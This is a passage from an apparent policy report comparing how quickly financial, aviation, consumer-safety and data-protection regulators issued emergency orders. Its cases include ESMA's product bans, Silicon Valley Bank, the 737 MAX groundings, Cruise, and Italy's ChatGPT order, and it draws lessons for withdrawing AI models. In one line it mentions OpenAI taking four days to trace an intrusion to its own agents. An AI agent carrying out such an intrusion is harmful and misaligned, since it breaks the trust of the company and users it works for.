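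ESMA can act only if there is a significant concern about investor protection or a threat to markets or financial stability, existing EU rules don't already address the problem, and national authorities have failed to act or not done enough. It can ban a product before anyone has sold it, according to its later review of the power (ESMA (2020)). Such a ban is the closest thing in financial regulation to blocking the release of an AI model.

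ESMA's board agreed on the measures on 23 March, 79 days after its power to impose them began. The ban on selling binary options to ordinary customers took effect on 2 July, so firms could keep selling them for 101 days after ESMA had decided on the ban. Limits on CFDs followed on 1 August. ESMA deliberately allowed most of the delay after March to give firms time to change their business models and computer systems.

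Each measure expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it, which it did three times. After the first review, *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) exempted some longer-lasting binary options because new evidence showed that they were unlikely to cause the same harm. These products ran for at least 90 days, and the seller had no stake in the customer losing. A permanent ban would have given ESMA less reason to reconsider so soon.

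Firms complained that they could not plan around a three-month rule. EU legislators have since extended the review period to six months and allowed measures to be renewed yearly after two renewals. By the time the original measures lapsed in July 2019, nearly all national authorities had adopted permanent rules. ESMA's temporary orders therefore led to lasting measures, as the Supreme Court thought the SEC's suspensions should.

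The results were mixed. The authorised market in binary options for ordinary customers practically disappeared. CFD customers paid lower costs and were less likely to end up owing money to their broker, but the share of profitable accounts stayed broadly the same. *ESMA admits*, an article about the first renewal on the trade site LeapRate, reported more bluntly in its headline that more customers lost money after the limits. ESMA's figures compare each period with the same period a year earlier, before a cryptocurrency trading boom collapsed, so some of the drop in trading might have happened anyway.

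Customers and firms also found ways around the rules. More customers asked brokers to reclassify them as professionals, whom the measures did not cover. Some brokers sent customers to firms outside the EU, and others repackaged the same bets under another legal name. An order that limits an AI model to vetted professionals would almost immediately lead more users to seek professional status.

The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority can restrict a product for up to twelve months without the usual public consultation, but it cannot simply renew the temporary rules when they end. It used this power on mini-bonds, a type of high-risk loan to companies, which firms were advertising to ordinary savers. London Capital & Finance, which had sold £237 million of them to about 11,600 people, collapsed in January 2019. That November, the authority announced a ban on mass marketing from 1 January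 2020, which it later made permanent. Skipping the consultation saved months, but the ban still took effect 11 months after the collapse.

### Silicon Valley Bank, hour by hour

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, went from an awkward announcement to closure in two days.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital |
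| Thursday 9 March, morning | The bank tells supervisors that deposits are stable |
| Thursday, over about eight hours | Customers ask to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits |
| Thursday afternoon | The Federal Reserve's head of supervision learns of the trouble |
| Thursday, close of business | The bank is about $958 million short of cash |
| Thursday evening | The chairman of the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, learns of the trouble |
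| Friday 10 March, 8:39 a.m. | California takes possession of the bank and appoints the FDIC to run it |
| Monday 13 March | The bank reopens under FDIC control, and all customers can reach their money |

The times when officials learned of the run come from testimony reported in Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023). Most of the rest comes from *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (2023), by California's banking commissioner, and from her department's published review.

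California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) closed Silicon Valley Bank with a two-page order. *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (DFPI, 2023) finds that the bank had too little cash, was insolvent and was operating unsafely. The department relied on these findings "separately and cumulatively", so any one would have been enough. None is an accusation that the bank broke the law. The order describes the bank as financially sound until the day before, which is generous given that the Federal Reserve (2023) told Congress the bank had "waited too long to address its problems".

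Regulators usually close a bank after business hours, with a buyer lined up. Fortune (2023) noted that they closed Silicon Valley Bank in the middle of a working day and named no buyer. Even so, depositors had already withdrawn about $36 billion. The closure stopped the remaining $6 billion of Thursday's requests and any further withdrawals on Friday, which the bank expected to be even larger.

Phones and social media had left regulators less time to respond to a bank run. In the largest earlier American run, at Washington Mutual in 2008, customers took 16 days to withdraw about 10% of deposits. Regulators at that time treated a loss of 2% in a day as a stress scenario. The same procedure could be fast enough in 2008 and too slow in 2023. As attackers get faster tools, regulators of AI models should expect the same problem.

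The quick closure also followed a long period of slow supervision. In November 2021, 16 months before the run, supervisors had written to the bank about weaknesses in how it managed its cash, and those problems were still unresolved the following August. Hewlett's department concluded that regulators had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Officials told Congress that they had enough tools once the crisis began, which is probably true, but by then closure was the main one left.

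### What AI developers have of this

Financial regulators can act quickly largely because of arrangements they made long before any emergency. Banks need a licence, markets produce continuous data, exchanges set the triggers for trading halts in advance, and everyone involved rehearses for emergencies. At most some of these arrangements exist for AI developers.

A bank needs a licence to take deposits, so its regulator already has examiners who know its books and a legal right to take it over. American law requires no licence to train or release a frontier model. Regulators can still identify the developers, since there are only a handful, but it is harder for them to see what happens inside those companies. A regulator that has to negotiate for access after the first warning loses time it could have spent responding.

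AI developers hold most of the data that regulators would need. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use minute by minute, whereas a regulator depends on reports. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even close supervision can leave a similar gap. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors heard on Thursday morning that deposits were stable, and California has since begun collecting reports from some banks as often as hourly. Better reporting would still not solve the problem OpenAI had in July, when the company took four days to trace an intrusion to its own agents.

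The triggers for trading halts are harder to copy for AI. A stock index is a single number that everyone accepts, and a 7% fall always means the same thing, but no comparable number measures how dangerous an AI model is. Several developers have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised to apply safeguards once a model reaches them, but the companies choose the thresholds, run the tests and can revise both. Some proposed AI laws would fix triggers in advance. A false alarm about AI would also be more disruptive than a needless 15-minute trading halt, so a crude trigger is harder to justify unless the pause is very short.

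Rehearsal would be the easiest of these practices for an AI regulator to copy. US market data systems test the circuit breakers four times a year, and the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each of the March 2020 halts. An AI regulator could run similar drills, for example by having each developer cut off a group of test accounts in one country and time how long that takes. Such a drill would have shown before June 2026 that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

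Bank regulators can also shut a bank on Friday and have its customers banking again on Monday. The FDIC created a temporary "bridge bank" to hold the accounts until it found a buyer two weeks later. If a hospital depends on an AI model, the obvious equivalent of a bridge bank is the previous version of that model. A regulator that requires developers to keep that version ready could order a withdrawal with much less fear of disrupting services that rely on the model.

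## Product-safety regulators: groundings, recalls and permission to proceed

In January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded one version of Boeing's 737 MAX the day after an accident in which nobody died. Five years earlier it had let the MAX keep flying for 135 days after a crash that killed 189 people, and grounded it only after a second crash killed another 157. The FAA had essentially the same powers both times, so its legal powers can't explain why it acted faster in 2024.

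### The 737 MAX: 135 days

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to all operators of an aircraft type. It told pilots to follow an existing checklist if the nose kept dropping by itself. It did not mention MCAS, because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff.

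In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force and assuming that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly. The committee treats this as a forecast of one crash every two years. That is a little unfair, because the estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and fewer than 400 were flying. If risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the same figures give perhaps a few per cent chance of another crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing's fix. That is still a high risk for an airliner, and the figure depends heavily on the guess about pilots.

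Boeing had evidence against that guess. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The committee found no sign that Boeing told the FAA about the test. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft.

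On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. China grounded its 96 MAX aircraft the next day. Its regulator said the accident had "some degree of similarity" to an earlier MAX crash, because both aircraft were new and had crashed during take-off (DW, *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes*, 2019). By Tuesday Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore had also grounded the aircraft, and Fortune (2019) reported a ban across the EU. At 6:10 that evening the FAA announced that it still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

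Canada grounded the 737 Max on Wednesday, relying on satellite data that *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies* (Wingrove, 2019) described as "new but inconclusive". The same morning, Boeing called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. It showed him the two flight paths laid over each other and said investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, which is the only position in which MCAS activates. Bahrami recommended a grounding to the acting administrator, and the FAA announced it at 3 p.m., about 85 hours after the second crash.

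The legal test was easy to meet. The administrator had to determine that an emergency related to air safety existed and required immediate action. The acting administrator's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), cited "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause. China's regulator had said nearly the same thing two days earlier. The FAA did not have to establish the cause or show that Boeing had broken a rule. This mattered because a draft FAA review from February had found no violation by Boeing. Under the order, aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again.

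Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the plane sooner. The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that, according to a later inquiry by the Transportation Department's inspector general, engineers in Seattle recommended a grounding after the second crash. One made a preliminary estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data, and senior officials decided to wait for that data.

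The FAA's caution after the second crash did not cause a third. If the engineer was right, waiting three and a half days carried a risk of a little under 2%. Leaving the aircraft in service for the 132 days between the two crashes did far more harm. For most of that time, the FAA had a plausible cause and an estimate of further deaths, and believed pilots would cope until the fix arrived. The inspector general found that waiting for data after the second crash was normal for the FAA, but called its processes "outdated", according to KTVZ (2023). The inspector general also recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, according to HSToday.

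### Twenty months on the ground

In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix for the MAX would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The aircraft was later grounded for 616 days.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents. It tested the new software, flew the aircraft, tried out new training on airline pilots from several countries and took public comments. Other faults emerged during this work. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the updated software, which had worked on simulators, and wiring bundles turned out to be too close together in about a dozen places.

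The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but no existing MAX could carry passengers until its operator had made the required changes and trained its pilots. The agency also decided to inspect each newly built aircraft itself.

Before the grounding, a slow fix put passengers at risk but did Boeing little harm. Afterwards, delay hurt Boeing too, because it could not deliver aircraft until it had satisfied the regulator, which had no particular reason to accept the first fix Boeing proposed. An emergency order against an AI model would probably also last much longer than its drafters expect, since people examine a system more closely once it has been stopped.

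### The door panel: one day

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The airline immediately grounded its 65 aircraft of that type, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Boeing 737-9 MAX Grounded Amid Renewed Concerns about Manufacturing Quality* (2024).

The FAA began collecting data the same day and grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Its order, *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), took effect for each operator on receipt. To issue it, the FAA had to determine that an unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It invited public comments only afterwards.

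| | First MAX crashes | 737-9 door panel |
|---|---|---|
| First accident | 29 October 2018 | 5 January 2024 |
| Grounding | 13 March 2019 | 6 January 2024 |
| Response time | 135 days | 1 day |
| Main evidence | Satellite tracks and a part from the wreckage | A missing panel |
| Time until the FAA allowed a return | 616 days | 18 days |

The 2024 order was the same kind of directive that the FAA had issued in November 2018, nine days after the first MAX crash. The FAA had therefore identified an unsafe condition in the MAX by then, and chose to give pilots a checklist. A checklist would not have worked in 2024, because pilots could not have secured a loose panel by following a procedure.

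A visible defect also made it easier to say when an aircraft was safe again, though the first estimates were optimistic. AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s* (2024) reported that inspections would take four to eight hours per aircraft. Alaska Airlines at first cleared 18 aircraft because it had recently checked their panels during maintenance, according to Flightradar24 (2024). But the FAA's directive required an inspection method that the agency had approved, and it did not approve one until 24 January, after what its administrator called "several weeks of information gathering". The approval allowed inspected aircraft to return to service, but the FAA at the same time barred Boeing from increasing MAX production.

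The FAA still does not act quickly in general. In 2023, two bird strikes activated a safety feature in MAX engines and exposed another hazard, smoke in the cockpit. An April 2026 inspector general's audit found that the FAA had largely followed its policies, but that its review board had not fully resolved several concerns raised by accident investigators, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026). A review board of the same type had seen the crash estimate in December 2018. The inspector general warned that pilots remained "vulnerable" to cockpit smoke, as quoted in AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

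### Treadmills, and the right to warn people

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most products sold in shops, but it has much less power to act alone. The U.S. Code's *Imminent hazards* allows the CPSC to file a case in a federal district court when a product poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury. A judge then decides whether the product is imminently hazardous and what to do about it.

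The Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally hold a formal hearing and conclude that a product is a "substantial product hazard" before it can order a recall. The company can then challenge the order in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that the agency therefore rarely tries to force a recall. A case it began in 2012 was only its second in 11 years.

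Instead, the CPSC negotiates. Companies must report a suspected hazard, generally within 24 hours, and most then agree to a recall. Under the Fast Track programme, a company can start a recall almost immediately, without the CPSC first determining that the product is dangerous. For a company that wants to cooperate, this is probably quicker than any emergency order.

Peloton at first resisted regulatory action over its Tread+ treadmill, whose rear roller could pull in children, pets and objects. In March 2021 the company disclosed that a child had died in an accident with the machine. On 17 April the CPSC (2021) warned families with small children to stop using it, citing 39 incidents. The notice also included Peloton's reply, which called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe to use as instructed.

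The CPSC had to print that reply. Under section 6(b) of its governing law, the agency must usually let a company contest information about its product before publishing it. The agency can move faster if it finds that public health and safety require a quick warning, as it did with Peloton, but it still has to include the company's comments. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*, Adler (2021) called section 6(b) a "gag order" and complained that the CPSC often has to negotiate for weeks before issuing any warning. He added that no other federal health and safety agency faces this restriction.

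The rule exists because a mistaken warning can ruin a harmless product, and a later correction won't necessarily bring the customers back. In this case the warning was justified. On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to stop selling the machines and refund their owners. By then the company knew of more than 70 incidents besides the death. The recalls covered about 126,000 treadmills of two models, according to *Peloton Recall Highlights Rise in Consumer Product Injuries During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), by the law firm Wiley. LexBlog quotes the company's apology for not engaging "more productively" with the CPSC from the outset.

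The dispute lasted less than seven weeks, which is reasonably fast for a negotiated result. But Peloton could keep selling throughout, so delay favoured the company. The CPSC's main source of pressure was its public warning. An AI regulator without the power to stop a release would need at least the right to issue a public warning that names the model, before the developer has agreed to the wording.

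### Cruise: a permit to suspend

In California, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver. The DMV could suspend the permits if it judged the cars unsafe or if Cruise misrepresented safety information, and it could do so immediately if public safety required it. It did not have to go to court, hold a recall hearing or make a finding about the whole industry.

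On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side collision and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned what the car did next. DMV officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video at the first meeting.

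Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video to officials, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The staff had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging. The firm did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators, though it was highly critical of the company's leadership. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with the national road-safety agency, leaving out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

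The DMV suspended the driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after it received the full video. It based the suspension on both the danger of the cars and the misrepresentation. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver at the wheel. Two days after the suspension, Cruise also stopped driverless trips in other states, where the DMV had no authority, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

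This is a close precedent for withdrawing an AI system. Every car ran the same software, so one accident was evidence about the whole fleet, and Cruise could take all its driverless cars off the road at once. The permit also let the DMV respond in steps, whereas a regulator that can only impose a ban may hesitate longer. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise had agreed.

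The DMV still depended on the company for video of the accident, but the permit made poor disclosure risky. A company that leaves out the worst part of an accident can lose its permission to operate, without the regulator having to prove exactly how dangerous the product is.

### Thirty days to object

American drug trials have a standstill period, like the mergers discussed earlier. Before a company gives an experimental drug to people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration the results of its laboratory and animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. It then waits 30 days. If the agency hasn't objected by then, the trial can begin.

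The agency objects by imposing a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. It can do this by telephone and send its written reasons up to 30 days later. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, and a failure by the company to supply enough information to assess the risk.

The second ground lets the drug regulator stop a trial from starting because it does not have enough data to allow it. This is largely the reverse of the FAA's position in March 2019, when the agency kept the MAX flying because it did not have enough data to ground the plane.

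A company might file on 1 June and leave out a worrying animal test. On 20 June a reviewer notices the gap and asks for the result. If the company sends it promptly and it looks harmless, the trial can start on 1 July. If the company stalls, the agency imposes a hold, and the trial cannot start until the company has answered and the agency has agreed. The agency has 30 days to consider a complete answer, but the company decides how soon that period begins. Nobody takes the drug while the two sides negotiate, whereas Peloton kept selling its product during weeks of negotiation.

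As with mergers, requiring the company to wait by default shifts the burden of speed to the company. The regulator still has a deadline, because the trial can proceed if the regulator doesn't object in time, and an understaffed agency could let a dangerous trial through by not reading the file soon enough. But the regulator knows when the review period starts, and does not have to detect the danger, find the company and draft an order after people are at risk.

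A review before release would not have caught the problem with MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, if nobody had asked the right question. In March 2006 six healthy men in London took a new drug, TGN1412, in a trial that the British regulator had approved. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The researchers had given them the drug minutes apart, so all six had received it before the first man became ill. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the next. Drug regulators use both pre-release review and staged release, which protect against different mistakes.

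Safe trials have to wait too, as harmless mergers do. A month is short compared with the years it takes to develop a drug, but it is a long time for AI companies. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days. Some proposals would still impose a waiting period before frontier models are released. Such a rule would also need an agreed list of what developers must file, because waiting only postpones the danger if regulators have nothing to review. Drug regulators have had decades to work out which tests matter, and nobody has an equally settled list for AI models.

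### Warning 30 countries at once

A dangerous toy found in Finland may also be on sale in Portugal, so national authorities share warnings about unsafe consumer products through Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), an alert system that covers the EU and its closest neighbours. When an authority orders a company to withdraw a product that poses a serious risk, or the company does so voluntarily, the authority notifies the European Commission. The Commission checks the notification and passes it to the other countries, whose authorities look for the product and report what they did.

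EU law defines a serious risk as one that calls for rapid intervention, given how likely and how severe the harm is, even if the harm is not immediate. Before restricting a product, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear from the company afterwards. EU law therefore already allows the kind of emergency order for consumer products, such as toasters and toys, that the EU's competition officials lack in practice.

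Once one authority has noticed a risk, Safety Gate helps the others notice it sooner, which shortens the first interval of their response time. They still have to decide for themselves what to do, and sometimes they disagree. The Commission can therefore impose a temporary measure across the EU if a serious risk requires one and national action isn't enough.

Dimethyl fumarate, an anti-mould chemical that manufacturers put in sachets inside sofas and shoes, caused severe skin burns and rashes in several countries. France banned it in December 2008, about five months before a ban took effect in some neighbouring countries. On 17 March 2009 the European Commission required every member state to keep products containing it off the market from 1 May, and it renewed this temporary ban each year until a permanent one replaced it.

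In March 2019, aviation regulators learned of the crash in Ethiopia within hours, but they took between one and three days to act because they disagreed about how much evidence they needed. Hosted AI models cross borders faster than physical products, and an alert system for them would be cheap to build, but it would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

### Why some orders came quickly

The door-panel case was easy because the defect was obvious and nobody could blame the pilots. The number of deaths does not explain which regulators acted quickly.

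Dangerous AI models are more likely to resemble MCAS. The fault would be in software, it might appear only in unusual conditions, and the developer could say that users had ignored its instructions. Peloton made this defence, and for months the FAA took a similar view of the Lion Air crash. A patch would always seem to be a few weeks away. Regulators tend to respond to such faults with a warning or a checklist. The FAA did this with the MAX and left it in service while waiting for the fix, and a second aircraft crashed before the fix was ready.

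In several of these cases the company also had the decisive evidence. Boeing had its simulator test result and Cruise had the video. A faster legal procedure would not have given the regulator either one. California's rule partly addresses this problem, because misleading the regulator was itself a reason to suspend the permit. The drug regulator can go further and refuse permission because information is missing.

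Companies can sometimes act before regulators do. Alaska Airlines grounded its fleet before the FAA did, and Fast Track recalls can begin before the CPSC has reached any conclusion. Companies are more willing to act early when continuing would be costly, as it was for Alaska after a hole opened in one of its aircraft. Peloton had an incentive to keep selling until the public warning. A permit requirement or a default waiting period gives companies a reason to cooperate before an emergency begins. A regulator that relies only on emergency powers has to create that incentive during the emergency.

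## Data-protection and online-safety orders against chatbots

In March 2023, ten days after a data leak at OpenAI, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT throughout the country. The Garante took another 19 months to reach a final decision, which a court later annulled.

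Data-protection and online-safety authorities issued the first urgent orders against AI chatbots under rules that were not written for AI. Those rules already applied to companies that process personal data and social networks that spread illegal images. Some authorities could therefore act within days, but only against dangers the rules covered.

### ChatGPT in Italy: four weeks offline

The Garante relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an authority temporarily restrict a company's use of personal data. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four suspected breaches: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people,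 and OpenAI had no way to check that users were at least 13, as its own terms required.

The Garante's president signed the order alone on 30 March. The authority's internal rules allow this when there is no time to convene the board, but an order signed this way lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April. A commentary circulated by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, objected that the order gave no reasons for the extraordinary urgency. The criticism seems fair, since ChatGPT had been public without age checks for four months.

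The order took effect on 31 March, when OpenAI received it. It did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but OpenAI could hardly comply while keeping it running, because a chatbot has to process what people type in order to answer them.

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, spoke to the board by video two days later, and then asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to this, and let them correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, a public information campaign and a plan for proper age checks, could be met later.

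ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI said it had fulfilled the conditions, SecurityWeek reported. The Garante had required an opt-out from training only for users in Italy, but according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI offered one to all European users.

The order worked well as an emergency measure. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, so it had good reason to hurry. But the changes were modest. A child could get past the age gate by entering a false age, and OpenAI could keep training on personal data without asking first, as long as people could object. A company can make such changes to its website and legal notices in 17 days, but removing a dangerous ability from a model could take much longer.

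### The fine that did not survive

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It formally accused OpenAI in January 2024 and fined it €15 million that November, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

Between those two dates, OpenAI came under a new regulator. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU base in one country answers mostly to that country's authority, its "lead authority". OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024.

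A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the Garante's decision a year later. Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland once the Irish base was recognised. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then. The court rejected this because a judge would have to examine the breaches to decide which authority could investigate them, when that question should be settled first.

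The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds, so it never decided whether the company had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the case had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI.

The judgment annulled only the 2024 decision and mentions no challenge to the emergency order. The Garante therefore got changes within a month through the emergency order, but its slower decision had no lasting effect. OpenAI has some reason to complain, because it lost four weeks of Italian business over accusations that no court has tested.

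### Three months under Article 66

The Garante could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no recognised EU base. To repeat the order today, it would have to use Article 66 of the GDPR.

Article 66 is an exception to the one-stop shop. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can impose provisional measures immediately, without the usual cooperation with the lead authority. The measures apply only in its own country and last at most three months. The authority must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned and to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together. It can also ask the board for an urgent binding decision, which is due within two weeks.

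A three-month order would have lasted until ChatGPT's return, but the Garante's final decision came 583 days after the emergency order. An authority that needs more than three months has to persuade the European Data Protection Board to act before its own measure expires. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, managed this in 2023. Its three-month ban on Meta targeting advertising at Norwegians by tracking their behaviour began on 4 August. On 27 October, a week before the ban ran out, the board told the Irish regulator to impose a lasting ban across the European Economic Area. Hamburg's authority failed in 2021, when the board declined to extend its order against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data.

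### DeepSeek, which did not negotiate

On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the two Chinese companies that ran DeepSeek, a chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times in a few days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante responded immediately, issuing an order on 30 January that restricted their use of Italians' data. The three-month limit did not apply because neither company had an EU base.

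The order probably did not stop Italians from using DeepSeek. The app had disappeared from Italy's Apple and Google stores the day before, which stopped new downloads there but did not disable the website or copies already on people's phones. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a consumer-protection case over DeepSeek's warnings about made-up answers. It later accepted the company's promise to make the warnings clearer for Italian users, which suggests that DeepSeek still had users in Italy.

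The Garante used the same power against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and moved faster against DeepSeek. OpenAI carried out the order against ChatGPT itself, but DeepSeek's developer did not do the same. The developer had also published the weights of its main models, so other companies could offer them in Italy whatever it did.

### Grok's training data, and the release that went ahead

The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for X (formerly Twitter). In 2024 it came closer than any other privacy regulator to delaying the release of a frontier model.

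On 7 May that year X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X added a specific opt-out only in mid-July, and "a technical mistake" delayed it further for some users. The regulator asked X to stop the processing and postpone the next version of Grok, which it believed X had trained on the same data. X refused both, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024).

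The regulator then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when people's rights urgently need protection. The case first came before a judge on 6 August and returned two days later. X wanted more time to answer. It called the requested orders "draconian" and said it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* reports that the judge refused to adjourn without a suitable undertaking, a binding promise to the court. X promised to stop processing the data at 10:30 the next morning.

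On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced. The judge had found the application urgent but never ruled on whether X had broken the law.

Needing a court's permission delayed the regulator by perhaps only three days in this case. Before that, it had lost far more time in what it called "extensive engagement" with X. The processing lasted 94 days in all.

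The promise covered the use of the posts but not the new model. xAI released Grok-2 in beta on 13 August, according to its announcement, reproduced by Notebookcheck. That was four days after the processing stopped. If the regulator was right about the training data, X gave up the data only after it was no longer useful for that model. An order restricting training data does little once the model is finished, so a regulator worried about a release has to make sure the order covers the release.

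### Grok's images: blocked in two countries, investigated in others

At the end of December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photographs. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, cites a New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 showed child sexual abuse.

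Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and it found that their replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images. Both governments had internet providers cut off access, so they did not need X's cooperation. Determined users can still evade such blocks.

The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom act faster by asking a court for an interim order requiring internet providers to block a service, if the service is probably breaking its duties and the risk of harm is too great to wait for proof. Ofcom did not seek such an order in January.

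X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Their blocks may have pushed X to change the feature, but so may the British investigation and the bad publicity, and we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

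### The interim measures the EU did not use

The European Commission had the power to order interim measures against the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and that power seems well suited to this case. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of a breach, and the matter must be urgent because users are at risk of serious damage. The damage need not be irreparable, whereas in competition cases it must be.

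The threat of suspension alone had worked before. On 22 April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a TikTok Lite feature that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the feature two days later.

The European Commission first ordered X to keep its internal records about the Grok chatbot until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). Maria Walsh, an Irish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to suspend Grok during the investigation (*European Commission should suspend Grok during investigation*). Ireland's Labour Party (2026) had told the Commission that the threshold for decisive action was already met.

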